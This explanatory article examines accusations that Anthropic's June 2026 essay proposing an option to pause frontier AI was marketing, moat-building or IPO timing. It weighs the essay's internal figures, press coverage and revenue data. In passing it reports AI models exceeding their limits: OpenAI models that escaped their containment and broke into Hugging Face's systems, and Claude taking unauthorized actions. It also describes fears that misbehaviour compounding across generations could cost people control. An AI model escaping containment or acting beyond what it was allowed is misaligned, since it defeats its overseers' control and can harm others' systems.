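# Accusations that Anthropic's June 2026 call for an AI pause option was marketing or moat-building

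## What Anthropic said on 4 June 2026 and how it was received

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an essay about AI systems that help build other AI systems. Its authors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote in the last section that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. Many news outlets reported this as a call for a global pause. Critics replied that the company was advertising its products, protecting its lead over competitors or preparing investors for its stock market listing. Some added that it did not want a pause. Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026) gathered nine reactions from technology, economics and politics, most of them hostile.

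### The company and its argument

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start the company in 2021. Huamani wrote in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading AI developers. It is also a large business. Its chatbot trails ChatGPT in app downloads, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* described its tools as hugely popular with web developers and corporate customers. Every accusation in the dispute starts from the fact that Anthropic sells advanced AI while warning about it.

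Favaro leads the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research body on AI's effects on society, and Clark is one of Anthropic's founders. They ask how close the development of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, has come to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. A month before the essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

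Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* ("the June essay") divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research. Favaro and Clark use company data, such as Claude having written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May, to argue that Claude now does much of the work in both, while people still choose the goals. They give two replies to the objection that choosing the goals is the part that matters. The first is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude is good at. The second is that even if Claude never acquires a researcher's judgement, each researcher can now direct far more work than before, so the pace still compounds.

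The authors then describe three futures. In the first, progress stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, which they believe is probably under way, AI does most of the development work while people set its direction and judge the results. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they say has not arrived and is not inevitable. They are least certain about how alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, would go in that third future. Models might find better solutions than people have, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control.

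The pause proposal takes up only the closing part of a long essay, and Clark did not always lead with it. He told Axios that the "big story" was the coming acceleration of AI progress, and the resulting article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, did not mention a pause. On the BBC's Newsnight the same day, he led with the need for a brake, saying that the AI industry has a gas pedal and no brake pedal, The Journal reported.

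### The proposal, clause by clause

In the closing section, Anthropic wrote that if it were possible to slow the technology effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing". It included the condition because a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic therefore approved of a slowdown in principle but declined to recommend one under present conditions.

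In a sentence that nearly every news report quoted, they favour giving the world "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and what they call societal structures can keep up. Creating this option would not oblige anyone to stop, and they do not ask any developer to stop now. They ask for systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had really slowed or stopped, and that would prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown as cover for jumping ahead in secret. The Anthropic Institute promised to research such systems and to "take actions" towards building them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, an Associated Press report, pointed out that the company did not specify which actions.

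Anthropic's statement about its own conduct is the most heavily qualified in the essay. The company wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Even with both conditions met, Anthropic says only that it expects to do this, not that it will. The statement also does not specify how many developers would have to join, or whether one refusal would free Anthropic to continue.

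Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the conditions for a meaningful pause are hard to meet. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. They consider even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying a pause, much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the inputs have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continues may gain the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as evidence that verification is possible, but say that such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". They add that a pause would be believable only if the labs had agreed when it should start, when it should end and who would settle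 disputes, but they don't propose answers to these questions.

The essay devotes one sentence to a pause by a single lab. It concedes that Anthropic could pause immediately, but says this would accomplish much less, because it would change which lab is in front without creating the wider deliberation that the essay finds missing. That sentence is the company's only explanation in the essay for not stopping first.

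Finally, Anthropic promised to organise conversations "in the coming months" with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish what comes out of them. This and the Institute's research are the only things it promised unconditionally.

### The headlines and the clarification

Press reports simplified all this in different ways. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), in Fortune, also said that the company "urges a global pause on development", although the article included the condition that labs in several countries stop together. *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), an AFP report in the Straits Times, opened by attributing the suggestion to signs that the latest models could escape human control. Favaro and Clark did not make that claim, and their closest passage describes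 a possible future in which misbehaviour compounds across generations. Later in June, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, still wrote in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that Anthropic had "called for a worldwide pause in frontier AI development", a pause Hahn thought structurally unlikely.

Gizmodo's version was the furthest from the text. Its article began by saying that Anthropic was urging a "unilateral slowdown", the one kind of slowdown that, according to the essay, would accomplish little. This looks like a mistake in word choice, because Gizmodo later wrote of "unilateral agreement" among developers around the world, where the context calls for a word like "universal". A few days later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* repeated the mistake, applying the essay's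 phrase about a good thing to "unilaterally tapping the brakes". Gizmodo did read the essay's tone closely in the first article, where it quoted a string of hedges ("If it were possible…we think…likely") and judged that Anthropic had made a suggestion more than a committed call to action.

Other newsrooms stayed closer to Anthropic's wording. The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) correctly presents the proposal as an option to pause rather than a call to pause now. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* opened with the idea that frontier companies "should be ready to slow down". But even careful reports tended to specify what would trigger a pause. The Irish Times (2026) wrote of a pause if advanced systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks,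 and The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* called recursive self-improvement the trigger that Anthropic names. The essay is about the danger of recursive self-improvement, but it lists the trigger for a pause among the questions still to be settled.

An Anthropic spokesperson then told Business Insider that the company was not calling for a pause. Business Insider paraphrased the spokesperson as saying that Anthropic would like its main competitors to set up systems that make a pause possible, and that it wants to study the matter now, before anyone considers such limits necessary. This agrees with Favaro and Clark's essay on the main point, so it is hard to call it a retreat. The emphasis differs slightly, since the paraphrase refers to systems at competitors, whereas in the essay every participating lab, including Anthropic, would have to let the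 others check it.

It is debatable how far Anthropic caused the confusion. It did say in June that a slowdown would probably be good, and it compared the task to nuclear arms control. Readers who concluded that Anthropic favours slowing down were right, but the company had asked for the option to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself. Its later wording was more urgent. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by September it wanted the industry to adopt a mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible", though it was still calling for the mechanism and not for a slowdown.

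Some people took the substance of the statement seriously. Mitt Romney, the former US senator, quoted news coverage of it and called AI safeguards the country's most urgent priority. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who has advised Meta, wrote that a pause binding all frontier developers "no longer seems so farfetched", but doubted that it could work for Chinese companies or open-source models. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay.

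### OpenAI's position and the June calendar

OpenAI's policy blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The blueprint is dated 2 June and OpenAI released it on 3 June, the day before Anthropic's essay appeared, so the line was not a reply to the essay. A reader could easily take it for a rebuke, however, because the Associated Press set it beside Anthropic's proposal as a different approach.

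The two documents differ on who should decide. OpenAI wanted elected governments to decide, with better information from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The centre would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. Favaro and Clark wrote mainly about labs agreeing among themselves and checking one another, with policymakers joining the discussion, and did not say who would adjudicate. The companies held similar views of the danger. OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade.

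Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI were also close on the remedy. On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which set out the company's plan, including an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed. Semafor remarked that OpenAI had now joined Anthropic both in filing for a stock market listing and in calling for a potential slowdown. Any suspicion warranted by the overlap between the warnings and the share sales therefore applies to both companies.

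The business events around the essay came close together:

- **May 2026:** Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, figures that Buntz (2026) gave in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.
- **1 June:** Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public.
- **4 June:** Anthropic published the June essay.
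- **8 June:** OpenAI said that it too had filed confidentially for an IPO.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model at that point, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI and Anthropic Keep Warning About a Future They’re Building* (2026).
- **10 June:** News came of a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on.

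### Five separate charges

Critics often ran their accusations together in a single post, but the accusations rest on different premises, and some of them pull against each other. Someone who believes that Anthropic asked for a freeze can accuse it of wanting to lock in its position. Someone who has noticed that it asked only for an option is more likely to complain that it offered nothing. The charges are these:

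1. Selling by fear: Anthropic alarms people because a warning about what its models may soon do also advertises how capable they are, a tactic for which the technology journalist Tae Kim used the sales term FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt".
2. Protecting a lead: a pause would hold competitors where they stand, which the economist Francesco Bianchi of Johns Hopkins University called "very convenient for a market leader".
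3. Shaping rules: governments turn first to the company that warned them, which lets it steer regulation against smaller firms and against open-weight models, those that anyone may download and run, as Kylan Gibbs of the AI company Inworld and Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics argued in Business Insider's survey.
4. Timing for the IPO: Anthropic published when it did to stir up excitement before selling shares, a suspicion that Nolan reported among observers.
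5. Committing to nothing: the conditions are so demanding that Anthropic will never have to act on them, so that the AI researcher Gary Marcus could call the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company does not plan to take.

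## The charge that fear was used to sell Claude

The accusation that Anthropic sells its models by frightening people predates the June essay. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad. In the 1970s, people in the computer industry used the term FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) for a dominant seller's habit of spreading doubts about competitors' machines so that nervous customers stayed with the safe choice. The financial blog ZeroHedge later applied the term to Anthropic with the phrase "Marketing FUD Playbook".

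The June essay doesn't fit the old sense of FUD well, because Favaro and Clark raise doubts about frontier AI in general, including Anthropic's own models. They come closest to it when they warn that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up, which encourages readers to count Anthropic among the cautious.

### Who made the charge

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, called Anthropic's proposal a "clever marketing trick" and its warning "misleading and overly exaggerated" (Irish Examiner, *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*). Birhane argued that Anthropic presents its systems as fully autonomous when they continually need people to check them, and that the company either lacks evidence for its claims or is not sharing it. Birhane thought the trick was a way to evade accountability by shifting responsibility from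 the people who design the system to the system itself.

Part of this criticism doesn't match what the essay says. Favaro and Clark write that full autonomy has not arrived, that people still choose the goals, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because most of the essay's important figures come from inside the company and outsiders cannot rerun the measurements.

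In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Rob Enderle, a technology analyst who often comments for the trade press, judged the reported productivity gains "likely to be legitimate" but called the talk of recursive self-improvement a calculated move to impress investors. He and Birhane agree that the essay was marketing but disagree about whether its figures are sound.

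In a post on X that Business Insider reproduced, Tae Kim listed "Anthropic FUD scaring normies" among the reasons fast-growing stocks had taken a "breather", along with strong jobs data, a possible rise in interest rates and a misread report on memory chips. Kim then told Anthropic to stop. Kim was complaining that Anthropic's warnings frighten investors away from technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings help sell Claude.

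The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest moral argument for the charge, first in a New York Times op-ed and then on a personal website. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the June essay an example of "doom trolling" and argues that labs should stop at once, and try to stop everyone else, if they believe their products may cause a catastrophe. If they don't believe it, Newport writes, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to benefit a few shareholders. Newport considers both positions indefensible and would like AI companies to explain what their tools do and what they cost, as other consumer companies do.

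The dilemma leaves out Favaro and Clark's position that the danger is real and that one lab stopping alone would do little about it. That position may be wrong, or suspiciously convenient, but someone can hold it without cynicism. A reader of Newport's site raised a different objection, that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their business carried grave risks and hid them. Another reader answered that concealment and doom trolling could both serve the share price. If so, people can't use the share price to tell which kind of company they are looking at.

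None of these critics offered data on how the essay affected Anthropic's sales. They gave their opinions in interviews, posts and columns within days or weeks of its publication.

### The argument in steps

Taken together, the criticisms form an argument like this:

1. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful tells buyers that the product is powerful.
2. Anthropic exaggerates how capable its models are and how fast they are improving.
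3. Anthropic profits from the remedy it proposes.
4. The warning is therefore a sales device.

The claim of exaggeration matters most. Without it, the essay could be an accurate warning that also flatters Anthropic, and an accurate warning is useful to the public whatever else it does. The conclusion also requires some evidence that such warnings bring in customers, which the earlier steps do not provide.

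### When danger is a selling point

Critics often compare AI companies with makers of ordinary products. Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer making a similar comparison with Ford. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* uses McDonald's, which, in a summary by the Japanese technology site TechFeed, never announces that it has made a burger so terrifyingly delicious that it cannot ethically serve it.

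No one would buy a truck because of a warning that it catches fire, but a warning that a burger is too delicious is an advertisement. Some warnings about AI resemble the one about the burger. A model that can find hidden flaws in software helps attackers, but it is also valuable to anyone defending a network, so a warning about this skill also advertises it. A warning about loss of control is more like the one about the truck, because telling a company that a coding assistant's successors might slip out of human control gives it no reason to buy the assistant.

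Favaro and Clark write about both kinds of danger, but most of their essay describes what Claude can already do, with charts and admiring remarks from employees. The possibility that misbehaviour compounds until people lose control takes up a few sentences. A Straits Times column, republished by Singapore Law Watch, reported the critics' view that the announcement was a "hidden marketing campaign" because it dwelt on Claude's powerful features and the company's lead. The columnist still thought Anthropic's concerns were valid.

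In July, Anthropic used the theme in a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) described in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. The commercial is the most direct evidence that warnings are part of how the company presents itself to the public, and it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic keeps them separate from its marketing.

Such an advertisement may sell conscientiousness more than power. Ian Dodson, who runs the Dublin education company AICertified, read the June essay that way in the Irish Examiner. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to remove limits on military uses. Dodson thought the company had since decided to live up to its reputation as "the moral guys", and that its interests happened to match those of consumers. That is also a commercial motive, but the advertising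 would work only as long as customers believed the company meant what it said.

### The figures behind the warning

The essay bases its claims about Claude on several internal Anthropic measurements, and Favaro and Clark attached a caveat to nearly all of them. Some of the figures involve Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public.

| Figure | What it measures | Caveat in the essay |
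|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Share of lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase, as of May 2026, that the company attributes to Claude | The attribution has gaps, which Anthropic thinks make the figure too low |
| 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Measures quantity over quality, and is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
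| 4 times | Median estimate by 130 research staff, in March 2026, of their output with Mythos Preview against their output with no AI | The true gain was probably somewhat lower |
| About 3 to about 52 times | How much faster Claude made a piece of code that trains a small AI model, from May 2025 to April 2026 | Depends on how much room the starting code leaves, and is not a real-world training speed-up |
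| 76% | Share of Claude's sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks that succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | A Claude model judges success, and changes in workload move the rate |
| 64% | Share of 129 research decisions in which Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course |

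These caveats count against the charge of exaggeration, since a company that only wanted to impress would be unlikely to disclose that its own headline number is inflated. But the eightfold figure appears unqualified in the essay's opening paragraphs, and its caveat comes much later. Nolan repeated the figure in Fortune without the caveat. The warning against relying on the 52 is in a footnote, while the main text concludes that Claude has become "superhuman" at this kind of optimisation.

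The eightfold figure also has two baselines. Anthropic compares today's output with that of 2021 to 2025 in the opening, but with that of 2024 alone further down. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two comparisons should not give the same multiple. The slip is small, but it affects the example Anthropic chose to put first.

The fourfold estimate depends on people's ability to imagine their own work without AI. Favaro and Clark concede that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and cite research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on developers who overestimate how much AI helps them. The speed-up test is more reliable because a computer can time the result. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster. But the test shows what Claude can do when someone else has set the goal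 and the measure of success, a part of research the essay already credits Claude with doing.

The figure on research decisions needs the most care, because it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked the 129 moments because the researcher had taken a detour, so Claude had a mistake to avoid. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed this too, in the last numbered footnote. The improvement between models, from 51% for the best model of November 2025 to 64% in April, is still informative.

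The essay's best example of AI doing research is an experiment Anthropic published in April. Teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

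Before the June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made an earlier version of the claim about code, saying that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. An outside check, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimated that the share of merged lines was closer to 50%, and that 90% was closer to the truth only if the count included scripts run once and thrown away. In the June essay, Anthropic reported the stricter measure, merged lines, and moved the 90% figure to a footnote, with the caveat that it includes scripts and experimental code. The company had overstated its case earlier, but by June it was using the kind of count its critics had asked for.

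Birhane's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer, because outsiders can't check some of what the labs know. Axios pointed out in September that the labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data from training runs months ahead. They therefore often warn about progress that no one else can see. That would explain why a well-founded warning sounds like hype, but it would also make an unfounded warning hard to disprove.

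### Evidence since June

Even accurate figures about code would not show how fast the models are improving. Favaro and Clark allow for this when they cite Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. *RSI Is the New AGI* noted that OpenAI also reported seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement in its current systems. But OpenAI sells models too, so its statement is weak independent confirmation.

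Both sides could use the results of a test from outside the companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, described a benchmark in which researchers at several universities had AI models play 70 new text-based games without telling them the rules or the aim. For every game, at least one person had solved it on the first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all the games in the easiest of seven tiers but only 20% of those in the hardest, where competing models solved fewer than 5%.

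The result supports the view that Claude is ahead of its competitors, but it also shows how much the best models struggle when nobody tells them the goal. Favaro and Clark admit a similar weakness, writing that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

The essay's more frightening suggestion, that people might lose control, became less hypothetical in July, when models that OpenAI was running escaped the closed setting meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. The accident was of the general kind that the essay had warned about, though it fell far short of models secretly shaping their successors.

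### GPT-2 and Mythos

Sceptics had heard an AI company call its work too dangerous before. In 2019, OpenAI said it would hold back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it some months later, according to TechFeed's summary of the BBC article. Anthropic's founders were still at OpenAI then. As soon as the June essay came out, the software developer Manton Reece wrote in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that these were the people who had worried about GPT-2, a model that now seems "quaint, not dangerous", and added that "maybe they're right this time".

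OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 is a good reason to doubt the AI industry's sense of proportion. It is weaker evidence of a sales tactic, because OpenAI wasn't yet selling the model. People who honestly misjudge a new technology may also behave at first the same way as people who exaggerate its danger to win customers.

Claude Mythos is a better test, because Anthropic had a large business by then. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was far better than human experts at finding security flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public, warning of severe consequences for the economy, public safety and national security. In the article that Naureckas quotes, Phillips said the industry had made the "too dangerous to release" move before. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that Emily Bender of the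 University of Washington saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

The first results supported the claim about the model's ability, though Anthropic supplied the main figure. In the June essay, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding flaws in important software. METR found that the model could handle tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, which is close to the limit of what METR could measure.

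The effect on safety is less clear. Favaro and Clark write that the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough, so a model that finds thousands more can leave defenders with a long list of known flaws they haven't fixed.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but placed half a dozen engineers inside the US National Security Agency to use the model for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Singapore Law Watch column. On 9 June, about two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for general release, the company released Fable 5, its most powerful model at that point. A critic can reasonably say that the alarm raised the company's standing while doing little to slow its business. But if Anthropic's count of flaws is right, Mythos could do what the company had announced, and the comparison with GPT-2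 fails on that point.

### Who gains from the remedy

An AI company that warns of cyberattacks can sell a defence against them, but the June essay offers no comparable product. It proposes systems for checking whether labs have slowed down, plus research and discussions that Anthropic promised to support. In September, Amodei went further and proposed that leading labs give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to this. Such access costs a company money and reduces its secrecy, though it may also reassure customers.

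Critics have suggested other ways Anthropic could profit. Reece observed that its revenue would continue during a pause while its competitors stood still, and Enderle thought the company was telling investors that such advanced technology needs massive funding to manage safely. These arguments, one about competitors and the other about Anthropic's share sale, could be right even if no one bought a Claude subscription out of fear.

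Bender and others argue that talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from the environmental damage and exploited labour behind their products. The BBC article added the argument that frightening stories encourage regulators to leave the matter to the companies. The June essay partly fits this description. Favaro and Clark mention electricity only as a possible limit on progress, and they don't discuss the contractors whose work the models depend on. The essay fits the argument about regulation less well, because they asked for policymakers and other people outside AI companies to take part in the decisions.

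Warnings can also harm the company that gives them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in a post reproduced by Business Insider that the government may nationalise a lab that compares its technology to nuclear weapons and then races ahead. Governments can restrict who may buy a model that they consider powerful. The Trump administration briefly limited foreign access to Fable 5 in June, Kahn noted, and the British government later began to study how losing such models would affect its economy.

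### Customers and public trust

Anthropic's revenue gives the sales theory little support. R&D World reported that the company's annual revenue rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in late May, mainly because of business customers and the coding tool Claude Code. Kahn put the rate at $65 billion by mid-August, again partly because of coding tools. The rate grew by nearly $8 billion a month before the essay and by $7 billion to $9 billion a month after it, depending on the exact dates of the figures, so there was no visible jump. But the Mythos announcement fell within the earlier period, and these totals can't show whether it increased sales.

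In September, when Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow the pace of development, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the pledges had unsettled some of the startups that buy from them. A promise to slow down is a different message from a description of powerful models, and a buyer who was impressed in June may well have been alarmed in September. Even so, the report is some of the only direct evidence about customers in the dispute, and it goes against the theory that fear sells.

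In August, the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of feeding the public's negative view of AI. He was speaking on the "All In" podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Baker feared that this would hurt AI companies and American leadership in the technology, and he wanted a more positive message. Opposition to data centres, which had spread across the United States, was part of his worry. Anyone who accepts Baker's account has to explain why a company would choose a sales method that turns the public against its product. One possible answer is that the whole industry shares the harm, while Anthropic alone gains the reputation for having the most powerful models.

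Amodei replied on X, which he rarely uses. He did not think that warnings about risks from him or other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's hostility, and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that the industry could win that trust back only by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer, not with "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet kept their big promises to benefit the world, and that people should be making that criticism "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

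Amodei had an obvious interest in this answer, but the timing of the backlash gives it some support. Until September, according to Axios, much of the public's anger was about tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. People can object to a data centre because of their power bill without being persuaded by an essay about recursive self-improvement. Job losses are less clear, since Sacks also complained that Anthropic had threatened half of white-collar jobs.

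That changed when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, an admission that is hard to see as an advertisement for Claude. Fortune (2026) described the political response as faster and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier episodes. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Such a law could bind Anthropic even if its competitors abroad did not agree to stop.

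## The charge that a pause would protect Anthropic's lead

Anthropic would lose its lead if a law stopped it while its foreign competitors carried on, but a pause that stopped everyone at once might preserve that lead, as critics concluded within a day of the June essay. On 5 June, Nield (2026) reported in *'They want to build a moat'*, for the technology site TechRadar, that Anthropic's warnings weren't convincing "the cynics". TechRadar put the accusation in quotation marks in its headline but didn't name a speaker, so readers can judge it only by the argument for it.

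Other critics made that argument under their own names. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked in SiliconANGLE's report whether Anthropic wanted a freeze to catch up or to keep its lead. He thought a freeze would "certainly help" the company keep its lead in sales to businesses, and perhaps gain more of the market. But he was glad to see Anthropic asking itself ethical questions, and wanted some regulation of AI sooner rather than later. Futurism was blunter and called the timing "convenient", because Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in value and a halt would "cement Anthropic's dominance".

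In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Amodei used the word this way on Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to Infinity Compliance, he advised founders against putting a thin layer on top of Claude that "doesn't have a moat", because then "anyone can eat that revenue".

A company with the best model has a moat only if something stops competitors from closing the gap, and normally very little does. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which makers of open-weight models, mostly Chinese, then imitate and turn into a cheap commodity. The article describes this as a legitimate case against investing in either company. If this account is right, a pause could give Anthropic a period in which nobody overtakes it, which the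 market doesn't offer.

The accusation therefore holds only if Anthropic was ahead in June 2026, a pause would keep its competitors behind it, its revenue would continue during the pause, and these advantages would outweigh what it lost by halting its own development.

### Stopping training without stopping sales

Reece, who raised the point about revenue "at the risk of being overly cynical", was right at least that a company can keep selling its existing models after it stops training new ones. Anthropic's proposal covered "frontier AI development" and set no limit on sales. It also left open whether releasing an already trained model would count as development.

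Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after the essay. According to Stratechery, it was a version of the withheld Mythos model with added safety guardrails. A freeze that began on 4 June and covered only training would have let Anthropic release Fable 5 while limiting competitors to models they had already finished training.

Selling also produces data that can be used for training. Labs increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, and Stratechery considers real-world use the most powerful source of material for it. With Fable, Anthropic began keeping records of all usage for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. The company said it would not train on these records, but Stratechery suspects it eventually will. If it does, a lab with many business customers could come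 out of a training pause better prepared than it went in.

A pause could also benefit Anthropic in a way the critics seem to have overlooked. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, said in DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) that Anthropic had stronger demand than OpenAI but less computing capacity. Many of the chips that train models can also run them for customers, so a training pause could relieve the shortage. However, Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute it had ordered, and it would have no new model to justify the expense.

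A freeze on sales, by contrast, would cut off the revenue on which the accusation depends. Anthropic would have less reason than most to want one, because it has more paying business customers to lose.

### Anthropic's standing in June 2026

Anthropic was ahead by most commercial measures. Investors valued it at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, although OpenAI had raised $186 billion since its founding and Anthropic $127 billion. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told DW that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic.

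DW also gave 2026 revenue forecasts of $47 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI. R&D World had reported $47 billion as the annual rate Anthropic had already reached in late May, so one of the publications may have mislabelled the number. Anthropic looks to be ahead in revenue either way.

OpenAI was far ahead with consumers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing, and Rolfes thought earning money from them was fundamentally harder than selling to companies. Domingos agreed that Anthropic led where most of the money was likely to be, but added that "things are still very fluid".

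Model quality is harder to rank. Futurism wrote that people generally viewed Anthropic's models as the best, especially for coding. Stratechery found that Fable 5 made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb", but said models had become hard to evaluate objectively on anything except coding. These are impressions, but they agree with the sales figures. Futurism and Mueller had good grounds for calling Anthropic a leader, at least among businesses.

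Anthropic would not necessarily benefit from a pause. Investors who value a company at $965 billion are mostly paying for growth they expect later, and some of that growth depends on better models. Hahn, who was suspicious of the proposal, wrote that those best placed to call for a pause have the greatest financial and strategic stakes "in continued development". If so, a pause would hurt Anthropic, and the company would come out ahead only if holding its competitors in place outweighed that harm.

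### A freeze with invented numbers

A small example shows what the answer depends on. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a leading company's model scores 100 points on some scale of ability and a follower's scores 90. The leader improves by 10 points a year and the follower by 20, so the follower catches up after a year, and they stay level from then on. The leader earns an extra $1 billion a year in profit for each point of its lead.

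Without a pause, the lead shrinks steadily from 10 points to zero over the first year. It averages 5 points that year and earns the leader $5 billion, then earns nothing in the second year. If both companies instead stop training for the first year but keep selling, the lead stays at 10 points and earns $10 billion. When training resumes in the second year, the lead shrinks steadily to zero and earns another $5 billion. The leader collects $15 billion over the two years instead of $5 billion, so the pause is worth $10 billion to it.

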